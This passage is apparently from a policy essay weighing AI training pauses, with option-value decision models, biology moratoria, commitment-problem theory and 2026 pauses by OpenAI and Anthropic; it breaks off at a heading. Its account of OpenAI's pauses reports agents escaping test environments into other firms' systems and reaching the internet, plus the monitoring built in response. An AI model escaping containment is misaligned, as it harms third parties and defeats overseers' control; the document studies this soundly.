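American and Chinese officials would also have to accept the same methods of checking. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists hard-to-falsify audit trails and legal protection for whistleblowers among the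 options, and warns that developers' own reports are no substitute for outside checks.

Much of this work has to happen before a pause begins. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with preparation, checking AI development could be about as manageable as checking nuclear arms was. Governments would need affordable ways to verify what chips are doing without exposing secrets. Baker also recommends building an incomplete inspection system early, with the legal authority to close its gaps quickly once political will exists. If inspectors get access only after a pause starts, the months they spend setting up add to the detection delay.

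## Deciding whether a reversible pause is worth trying

A developer that is unsure whether its next model is dangerous can train it anyway, abandon it permanently, or pause to learn more. Pausing is worth the delay only if the developer might learn something that would change its decision. In the 1970s, economists worked out how to value this kind of waiting in decisions about land.

### The value of keeping a choice open

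Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the idea in 1974, and Claude Henry published it separately the same year. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. Nobody can undo the development, but an owner who leaves the land alone can still develop it next year. Suppose the owner will know by then what each use is worth. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the option value of waiting, in effect, as

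*V* = E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*])

*D* and *P* are next year's payoffs from developing and preserving the land, and E means the average expected today. An owner who waits can see both payoffs before choosing the larger one, while an owner who decides now can only compare averages. If preserving is worth 0 and developing is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, deciding now is worth 0 and waiting is worth 5. *V* is never negative, since the owner can always ignore the new information.

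Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later applied similar reasoning to business investment, and Fisher shows that the two models are equivalent. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) describes a firm that can spend $800 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At 10 percent interest, building now is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, even though the firm loses a year's sales. But if the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the lost sales would be worth more than the information.

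A pause leaves an AI developer free to train a model later or to destroy its means of training, either of which could be an irreversible mistake. If it trains a dangerous model, it may lose control of the model or have the weights stolen. It may lose the benefits of a model that would have been safe if it destroys its means of training.

Pausing to learn more helps only if the developer can get the information it needs during the pause. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) distinguish learning that happens without development from learning that requires it. Biologists can study the medicinal value of wild plants while the land stays untouched, but an oil company has to drill to find out whether oil is there. If only development produces the information, the case for some development is stronger.

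A developer can test its current model for deception, or repair its security, without training a stronger one. But it may be unable to learn whether a method of control will still work on a stronger model until that model exists. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the interests of people alive today and finds that, under many assumptions, developers should move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

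### A worked decision

Suppose a developer loses 1 unit of value for each month of a three-month pause, and the pause has a 20 percent chance of revealing a danger that is worth 30 units to avoid. On average the pause gains 0.2 × 30 = 6 units and loses 3, so it is worth trying. Giving up the technology permanently would avoid the same danger but lose 40 units, mainly the technology's benefits. That loss is larger than the average gain of 6, and would be larger than the gain of 30 even if the danger were certain.

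This result assumes that three months of testing would find any danger that exists. If testing finds it only half the time, the pause gains 3 and breaks even. Renunciation can then be the better choice if the stakes are higher. If avoiding the danger were worth 1,000, the pause would be worth 0.1 × 1,000 − 3 = 97 and renunciation 0.2 × 1,000 − 40 = 160. Someone who expects a catastrophe on that scale and has little faith in the tests can prefer renunciation to a trial pause without contradiction.

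A developer may also find the danger and resume anyway, perhaps because a rival is catching up. If the chance of this is *q*, the expected gain from the pause falls to 6 × (1 − *q*), and the pause is no longer worth trying once *q* exceeds one half.

A short restart time therefore reduces the loss from pausing, because the developer can return to work as soon as the findings are reassuring. It also raises *q*, because nothing physical prevents the developer from resuming after bad news. Suppose *q* is 60 percent, so that the pause gains 2.4 and loses 3. If the developer accepts restrictions that raise the loss to 4 but cut *q* to 20 percent, the gain rises to 4.8 and the pause becomes worthwhile.

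### When a month of research pays for itself

The example treats the danger as a single fact that the pause either finds or misses. Safety research may instead reduce the risk a little each month. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models this case and puts the value of a month's pause at

*v* = *mA* − *w*

*A* is the danger still ahead if development continues, *m* is roughly the fraction of it that a month of research removes, and *w* is the danger from running the current model for another month. The paper measures danger as cumulative hazard *H*, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*).

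The paper's scenario covers the 18 months between AI that can do all software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually every intellectual task. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, so *A* is 1.386 at the start. With *m* at 0.086 and *w* at 0.002, the first month of pause is worth 0.117, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent. If the developer also moves its research chips to safety work, knowledge grows about twice as fast, and a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance to 15 percent.

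A late pause does much less good. From month 16.7, even a pause with the extra safety work makes matters worse, because the current model is already dangerous and there is little development left to make safer. Bostrom's preference for a later pause makes more sense if researchers learn more from studying stronger models. In a version where safety research becomes three times as productive and half of the early knowledge becomes outdated, the best start moves to month 9.2, but waiting until then only cuts the remaining risk from 30 percent to 27 percent.

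These percentages are the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The formula is more useful than the figures because a developer can use it to work out what to estimate before pausing.

### What resuming does not recover

The 1 unit a month in the example has to cover everything the developer doesn't regain when it resumes, including any lead it has lost. In Gan's model, a rival catches up after 12 months if the leader stays halted, and a leader that resumes sooner keeps only part of its advantage. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) argues that the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. It also suggests that American companies could end up with a larger lead if they used the time to protect their models from theft. That would depend on how much of China's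 progress comes from copying.

A pause need not reduce revenue at first. In the AI Futures Project's simplest proposal, companies use all their chips to serve customers during a pause, so they keep earning income from existing models. They lose the income that better models would have brought in sooner. A developer that uses the chips for safety research gives up more in the short run. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a policy of 7.5 months of safety research followed by development at full speed, so every milestone arrives 7.5 months late. Under this policy, customers lose about half the value of the service over two years but only 4.1 percent over five years.

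Researchers who want to build the most advanced models may leave for a competitor that is still training them. Investors who paid for data centers because they expected new models may demand better terms next time, although some might be reassured by a developer that stopped to fix a serious fault. Even a short pause could trigger either loss, so neither grows steadily with the length of the pause. If these one-time losses add 2 units, the total loss from the pause in the example rises from 3 to 5, and the pause is no longer worth trying once *q* exceeds one in six.

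A pause that finds nothing can also make people less willing to act on the next warning. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith worries that badly judged or badly run restraint could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, still favors "building the brakes", meaning that society should prepare to be able to stop if stronger evidence arrives. A trial pause can help with that, because the people who run it learn how to run the next one. Whether a pause that finds nothing weakens or strengthens the next response probably depends on whether the developer said beforehand that this was a likely result.

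### Does a pause make later progress more abrupt?

A common objection to pausing is that chips continue to accumulate while training stops, creating what people in the field call a compute overhang. When the pause ends, developers can use all these chips at once, and AI may improve so fast that nobody has time to find and fix problems at each level of capability. The AI Futures Project compares the unused chips to "dry tinder" and warns that they could cause a very fast takeoff when an international agreement collapses.

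The effect grows with the length of the pause. If compute grows fourfold a year, as Gan assumes, research would go about 19 percent faster after a three-month pause and twice as fast after a one-year pause. The objection therefore has little force against a short trial, but it matters much more for an agreement meant to last several years.

Faster progress after a pause might even reduce the total risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* finds that a year's pause at the start of its scenario lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if safety research achieves nothing, because the developer waits while its AI is still fairly harmless and then spends less time at the more dangerous levels. The same pause raises the risk if it starts after month 12.8. The paper assumes, though, that a given step in ability is equally dangerous whether the developer takes it quickly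 or slowly. People who worry about an overhang think quick steps are more dangerous, and the paper acknowledges that the result could reverse if they are right.

A better reply is that developers don't have to use all their chips when they resume. In the same model, a developer that normally uses half its compute to make models more capable could return to its old schedule after a year's pause by using an eighth of its compute for that work. After a three-month pause, it would need about 35 percent. The rest could go to customers or safety research. But a developer in a race would be tempted to use everything, so any limit on the restart has to be part of the pause from the beginning. Limiting new chips would also prevent the build-up. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, a 2026 online forum post, leaves open whether an agreement should do so.

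### Three pauses in biology

Biologists have stopped work over safety fears several times and usually resumed it under new rules. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried most about giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and about inserting DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer.

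The pause on recombinant DNA lasted about seven months. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead, with precautions matched to the estimated danger. These included using weakened bacteria that would not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in June 1976.

The scientists at Asilomar had learned how to work more safely, but they still did not know how dangerous the experiments were. Some of the best evidence came later in the 1970s, when researchers in a high-security laboratory put DNA from a mouse tumor virus into bacteria. The DNA proved far less infectious than the virus itself, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines. Biologists could not have waited for this result before resuming, because they had to do the experiments to get it. It was learning that required development,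 in Fisher and Hanemann's sense.

A pause on some H5N1 bird flu research was planned for 60 days and lasted a year. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, and in January 2012 they and other flu researchers announced a halt to such work. The pause gave governments time to write rules and to argue over whether to publish the two studies, which both came out by that summer. In March 2012 the United States required its agencies to review research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, and in February 2013 it added a special review for funding H5N1 experiments of this kind. Nobody learned during the pause whether the altered viruses would spread between people.

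In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the United States stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research. The pause covered experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread through the air between mammals. The government commissioned a long study of risks and benefits, and its advisory board concluded in 2016 that only a small part of the research needed extra oversight. Funding resumed in December 2017 under a rule that required a special review of projects likely to create more dangerous pandemic viruses.

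All three pauses produced rules, but they produced less evidence about the danger. They also show that planners can badly misjudge how long a pause will take. If the three-month pause in the worked example overran as much as the H5N1 halt, it would last about 18 months and lose 18 units for an expected gain of 6. Most of these biologists could work on something else and had no large business waiting for the results, so an AI developer might feel more pressure to finish on time than they did.

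### Lifted quickly or hardened into a ban

Matthew Barnett argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that moratoria broadly fall into two types, those that are soon lifted and those that become indefinite bans. He puts the 1974 and 2014 biology pauses in the first group, and the bans on human cloning and on inheritable changes to human genes in the second. The second group also includes the 1958 nuclear test moratorium, which he says the 1963 test ban treaty made permanent.

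The biology pauses fit this division poorly. Three years is not especially quick, and none of the three pauses ended with researchers simply regaining their earlier freedom. The dispute over gain-of-function research also reopened in May 2025, when President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for the dangerous kind. The nuclear example fits even less well. The Soviet Union and the United States broke off the 1958 moratorium in 1961 and tested heavily before they signed the treaty, which still allowed underground tests.

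Barnett's best example of a temporary halt that became permanent is Germany's suspension of nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The government planned it for three months, but it led to the closure of every nuclear plant in the country. Many people in Germany had wanted a ban for years, though, and the country had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. It had extended the plants' lives only a few months before the accident.

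Pauses can end in regulated work, a ban, a collapse or another pause, but there are too few cases here to estimate how likely each outcome is. Barnett still identifies a risk that the worked example left out. Let *h* be the chance that the pause turns into permanent renunciation, at a cost of 40 instead of 3. If the pause otherwise works as planned, its net value is 3 − 37*h*, which falls below zero once *h* exceeds about 8 percent. Barnett estimates a 10 to 50 percent chance of legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end. But that estimate covers every route to such restrictions, so it is weak evidence about *h* for a single company's three-month halt.

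A pause on AI is more likely to harden because nobody can strictly prove that a new model is safe. The model might hide its intentions even under close examination. Barnett therefore expects that a pause requiring such proof would be extended by default. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 ended within weeks, but they were mostly for security repairs, which the company could complete and check.

### What to write down before pausing

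A developer or government can reduce both risks, early resumption and hardening, by settling the terms before the pause begins. The question the pause is meant to answer should be narrow enough to answer in the time allowed. For example, testers can find out in weeks whether a particular model can escape its test environment under a specified set of attacks, but they could study whether the next model is "safe" indefinitely. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes in a 2026 report that governments set thresholds in advance for the kinds of automated AI research that would call for slowing down. People who disagree about how soon AI will reach a threshold might still agree on what to do if it does.

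Someone other than the developer should judge the answer, since the developer gains most from resuming. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government average the estimates of several outside assessors who have the same access as employees. It also expects companies to press the assessors for favorable findings, so the terms of the pause should name them before anyone knows the results. Judging is harder between countries because, as Carlsmith points out, a safety assessment may expose the methods behind a model, and a government would not trust an international body to keep those methods from its rivals. An international pause may therefore have to rely on questions that assessors can answer without seeing those methods.

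The terms must also specify what happens if the pause is due to end and the question is still unanswered. Automatic resumption encourages a developer to simply wait, while automatic extension gives opponents of the technology a reason to keep the question open. If the danger would do 30 times as much harm as a month's delay, another month is justified only if it has at least a 1-in-30 chance of revealing the danger. The terms could allow the judges one extension, for a test they can name. Otherwise, the developer would resume on schedule, under a limit on compute. If the possible harm is catastrophic and the tests are poor, extension is the safer default. If only further development can answer the question, the developer could resume just the experiments needed to answer it, in a secure facility, as biologists did with the mouse virus.

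## Learning from the pauses and pledges of AI developers

OpenAI had set one condition for a pause before it first paused on safety grounds. Its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on dangerous capabilities, committed the company to stop developing any model that reached a "critical" level of risk until it had better safeguards, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The first pause came in the summer of 2026, after agents under test broke out of their test environment and into other companies' systems in July. OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training reached the internet through a gap in the company's network controls.

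### The summer pause

The summer pause had another reason besides the July incident. On August 7 OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. A model with such abilities can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems on its own. A White House official said OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

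OpenAI stopped different kinds of work for different lengths of time. Right after the incident, it stopped running its most advanced models in any research job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored limited code execution. The two-week halt covered only reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run was still on hold when OpenAI published its account on August 18. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued throughout.

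OpenAI judged for itself when each part of the pause could end. It said it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead with the largest run, but it did not say how much.

By August 18 OpenAI had begun to isolate risky jobs so that a single break-in would not open a path to the internet. It had also extended automated monitoring to all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of flagging suspicious activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they must stop the job. OpenAI put the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the compute being monitored. The Next Web noted that the company did not disclose what share of its total compute is monitored, so outsiders cannot calculate the total overhead.

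Outsiders could check very little of this. OpenAI had not yet published a technical account of the incident, and Forlini concluded that without one it was hard to say whether the new safeguards were adequate. The company had brought in METR, Redwood Research (an AI safety group) and the security firm CrowdStrike to study the incident, not to confirm that training had stopped. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had told reporters earlier in August that it was pausing some work. It gave the length only on August 18, which would have been too late for a rival that wanted to match the two-week halt.

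On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the critical threshold and described the stronger safeguards it would need. This is consistent with the framework, which required a halt only until better safeguards were ready. But OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time, so it was setting a rule that it also had to follow.

### The September pause

When the agent reached the internet on September 20, OpenAI at first stopped only the training run involved. It later widened the halt to all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, as IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The full halt therefore lasted somewhat less than the eleven days between the incident and the restart on October 1.

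OpenAI set clearer conditions for resuming this time. It would first confirm that the gap was closed and do more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It abandoned the affected run even though its scoring had correctly penalized the behavior.

The September incident also showed that the summer pause had ended too early, at least for security. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades OpenAI made after July had proved insufficient. OpenAI had misjudged its own repairs, which strengthens the case for having someone outside the company assess them.

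OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had restarted frontier training on October 1, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. A rival relying on OpenAI's announcements would have learned of the restart 22 days late, a delay about twice as long as the pause.

The most advanced models are now trained without internet access. Outside testers also had more to examine than in August. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Their findings concerned the security of those systems, but a rival would also want to know whether the chips had been idle.

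OpenAI also changed its procedures. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The eventual goal is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. These changes make a future halt quicker, but OpenAI still decides whether to order one.

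### How rivals behaved

No rival announced a matching halt in August or September. Days before OpenAI's August notice, Anthropic had argued that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, and cited a 186-page risk report. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

Anthropic's position changed within a month. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was speeding up AI research and that the July incident had revealed a danger that every leading developer should treat as its own. He did not cite OpenAI's pause as a reason, so the incident seems to have influenced Anthropic more than the pause did.

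On November 30 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026).

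| Developer and work halted | Length | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | 2 weeks in summer 2026 | Better security and monitoring |
| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 18 | More evidence of alignment, amount unstated |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Up to 11 days, ending October 1 | Network gap closed, more red-teaming |
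| Anthropic: pretraining of the next model | At least 6 weeks from November | Better security and alignment |

OpenAI had been training its most advanced models again for at least a month when Anthropic's delay began. The two pauses did not overlap, and neither company was waiting for the other. Amodei wrote that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead is three months, a six-week delay uses up almost half of it and an eleven-day halt uses up about an eighth.

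Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic stopped. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose a sham after such a public statement. By then Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators who have the same kind of access as employees, and those evaluators would be well placed to settle the question.

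Amodei expects good practices to spread without a formal agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, after which those companies tend to take more interest in the practices. Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race for capability as well as safety, and thinks even the best current safety practice is inadequate. Hiring may be a good way to spread a testing method or a form of outside access, but it seems less likely to spread a pause, since a researcher who wants to build the next model has a reason to prefer a company that is still building it.

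### Pledges that companies weakened

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped that commitment in Version 3.0, in February 2026. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said that a company could not meet some of the old policy's strictest requirements without help from government or the rest of the industry.

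The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic still promises to delay development, but only if its leaders believe both that the company is ahead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. This promise is easier to keep than the 2023 version because it lapses when a delay would hurt the company most. It also relies on Anthropic's own view of its lead, which rivals cannot check.

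In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Because of the announcement, others would at least know that the restraint had loosened, but OpenAI makes all of these judgments itself.

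Google's change concerned the use of AI, so it is a looser comparison. In 2018 the company pledged not to design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both pledges in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, justified the new principles by citing a global competition for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should win. Google reversed this restraint by rewriting a page of principles, without having to rebuild a plant or recover a stockpile.

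All three companies cited competition, and none had promised the kind of notice that the United States gave before it left the INF Treaty. A developer can also hold back without having pledged to. Nine months after it dropped its general commitment to pause, Anthropic delayed a model, though no published rule obviously required it to. Someone judging a developer should probably give more weight to its present reasons for stopping than to its past promises to stop.

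### The terms developers offer

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to pause later.

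The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording, but he also said that the July incident had forced OpenAI to pause some of its own training. The signatories' claim makes sense for a slowdown long enough for a company to lose its lead, but OpenAI's pause showed that it doesn't hold for a few weeks of repairs.

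Amodei's proposals became stricter over the following months. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had called for outside testing of powerful models and for government power to block their release, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. He left tougher measures for later. The September essay set out three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access.
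2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and made the other two depend on others. The United States and China have since moved slightly closer to the third by agreeing to set up a hotline for AI incidents.

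In November Amodei proposed a law that could block training as well as release when a model reaches a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. He also wants a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. Anthropic will try a voluntary version, waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on stronger ones. Amodei suggests that the law might require 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long, which gives a rough idea of how much more restraint Anthropic would accept if its American rivals had to accept it too.

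Amodei still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise is broad but specifies no test, so outsiders could not tell when Anthropic should keep it.

OpenAI offered its own terms on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each successive threshold. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground, and did not specify where the first threshold should be.

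These terms also suit the companies that offer them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic called for a slowdown while it was winning the race and preparing to list its shares. If every company slows equally, the leader stays ahead. A company in fourth place might therefore view the proposal differently, though the benefit to Anthropic does not make the proposal insincere or wrong.

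In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that the terms are far too modest. He thinks making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, much longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate with China, and resume slowly only if the talks failed. Amodei and Lifland differ mainly over how long safety research needs. Domestic rules might provide enough time if another year or two would greatly reduce the danger, as Amodei wrote in September, but they would not if the research needs a decade.

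### Can developers afford to stop?

An optimist could say that the events of 2026 showed that AI developers can pause important work and resume it at little financial cost. OpenAI halted important work twice, for about 25 days in all, and continued toward releasing Astra. Experts who spoke to Fortune estimated that it spent $4 million to $15 million on compute to investigate the July incident, a small sum for a company that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it disclosed its delay, less than two weeks after they began trading.

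The share price is weak evidence. Amodei's essay also covered many other topics, and investors may have been unconcerned by the delay because they thought Anthropic was well ahead. OpenAI's losses are also hard to measure this soon. Altman said the summer pause would affect later releases, so any lost revenue was still to come, and the company has since said that halting training and evaluation hurt it competitively.

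A skeptic could reply that OpenAI had to stop, because a company whose agents break into other firms' systems has legal and commercial reasons to fix the problem, whether or not it worries about catastrophe. OpenAI ended both pauses once it was satisfied with the repairs, and the first repairs failed. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought the summer effort looked genuine but expected its length to depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

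The skeptic's explanation of OpenAI's pauses is the better one, but it fits Anthropic's delay less well. Anthropic was not responding to an incident, and its six-week delay is longer than the 29 days of pretraining in the earlier worked example. It did have private reasons to wait, since stolen weights would help its competitors. Together, the three halts are decent evidence that a leading developer with products to sell can stop some of its training for several weeks without serious harm to its business. That evidence does not extend well to halts of several months, because the damage from falling behind may not appear until a rival catches up.

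No developer has yet held a pause while a rival overtook it. OpenAI's halts were too short for that to happen, and Anthropic's was only weeks old in early December. The closest evidence is what the two companies have written about such a case. Both have reserved the right to do less if others do less. If a competitor has released a stronger model by January and Anthropic's safety work is unfinished, Anthropic will have to decide whether to extend its delay as it promised.

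## Judging whether rivals will believe a pause

A rival that sees a developer pause has to predict when the developer will resume. The rival may doubt the developer's sincerity, or it may believe the developer is sincere but still expect it to resume once it has enough to gain. A developer can ease doubts about its sincerity by doing something that only a sincere developer would do. The expectation that it will resume when tempted is harder to remove, because the developer has to change what it will be able to do later or what it would gain by resuming.

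### Why a sincere promise can be hard to believe

War harms both sides, so both would be better off settling on the same terms without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why countries fight anyway. One of his answers is the commitment problem. Two countries may both prefer a settlement and still fail to reach it, because no higher authority could stop one of them from breaking it later. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid.

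The countries in Fearon's model know each other's motives perfectly, and those motives never change. They distrust each other only because one of them will later be able to gain by breaking its word. So even if a rival knows that a developer sincerely intends to pause for a year, if resuming in month six would put the developer far ahead, the rival has to allow for the developer doing so.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced several kinds of commitment problem to the same cause, which is a large and rapid shift in power. A country that expects to grow stronger must offer its rival enough to keep it from fighting now. Most of what it can offer lies in the future, when it will be strong enough to withhold it. The bargain fails if

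*δM*₁′ − *M*₁ > *B* − (*M*₁ + *M*₂)

*M*₁ and *M*₂ are what the rising country and its rival could each secure by fighting now, and *M*₁′ is what the rising country could secure by fighting one period later. *B* is the total value they are dividing, and *δ* is the weight they give to the next period relative to this one. The left side measures the shift in power, and the right side is what the two countries save by not fighting.

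Suppose *B* is 10, *δ* is 0.9 and fighting destroys a fifth of the total, so the two countries save 2 by avoiding it. If the rising country's chance of winning jumps from 50 to 90 percent in one period, *M*₁ goes from 4 to 7.2. The left side is then 2.48, which is more than 2, so the rival does better to fight at once. If the same rise takes four periods, at ten percentage points per period, the left side never exceeds 0.32 and the obstacle disappears.

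A rival that rejects an AI pause will usually keep training rather than fight, but its decision still depends on how quickly the other side could gain a decisive capability after resuming. This breakout time matters more to a pause's credibility than restart time. A developer that could reach a decisive capability within weeks of resuming is hard to trust, however good its intentions. One that could restart its chips in minutes but would then need two years of work is easier to trust, because its rival would have time to respond.

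Fearon adds that a rising country can sometimes gain by giving up part of its new strength, because this removes its rival's reason to attack. The economist Thomas Schelling had made a similar argument in the 1950s. He proposed that states could make their commitments more believable by limiting their own options, as Reiter (2025) explains in *Introduction*, a book chapter on credibility.

### When an act reveals intentions

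A rival learns little from an announcement that requires no sacrifice, because a developer that planned to cheat would make it too. An act is informative only if such a developer would not find it worth copying. Political scientists call such an act a costly signal.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished between two kinds of cost a leader can take on: sinking costs, by paying for something up front, and tying hands, by arranging to suffer later for breaking a commitment. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars had often confused signaling with commitment before Fearon separated them. Sunk costs can only signal, whereas tied hands also change what the leader will want to do later.

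Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more kinds by asking when the signaler pays and whether the cost depends on what it does next:

| | Same cost whatever the signaler does next | Cost depends on what the signaler does next |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk cost: building a nuclear base in an ally's country | Reducible cost: building bomb shelters, which recover some of their cost if the country carries out its threat to fight |
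| Paid later | Installment cost: maintaining the base | Tied hands: losing face after breaking a public promise |

Quek tested all four in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited online. Each person read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory, and that the threat carried one of the four kinds of cost. The cost was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. People then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

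| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Three of the four kinds of cost made the threat clearly more believable when set at 10. For the fourth, installment costs, the rise of 0.35 could easily be chance (*p* = 0.147). When set at 2, only reducible costs helped. The other kinds may not have helped at that level because a half-hearted signal suggests weak resolve.

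Changes within each row are more reliable than comparisons between rows. The threat that cost nothing was in effect the same in all four experiments, yet its average rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone seems to have changed people's answers more than most of the costs did. Quek also tested threats to fight, not promises to hold back. In Quek's earlier bargaining-game experiments, receivers gave way just as often without a costly signal as with one.

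### What a pause costs, and when

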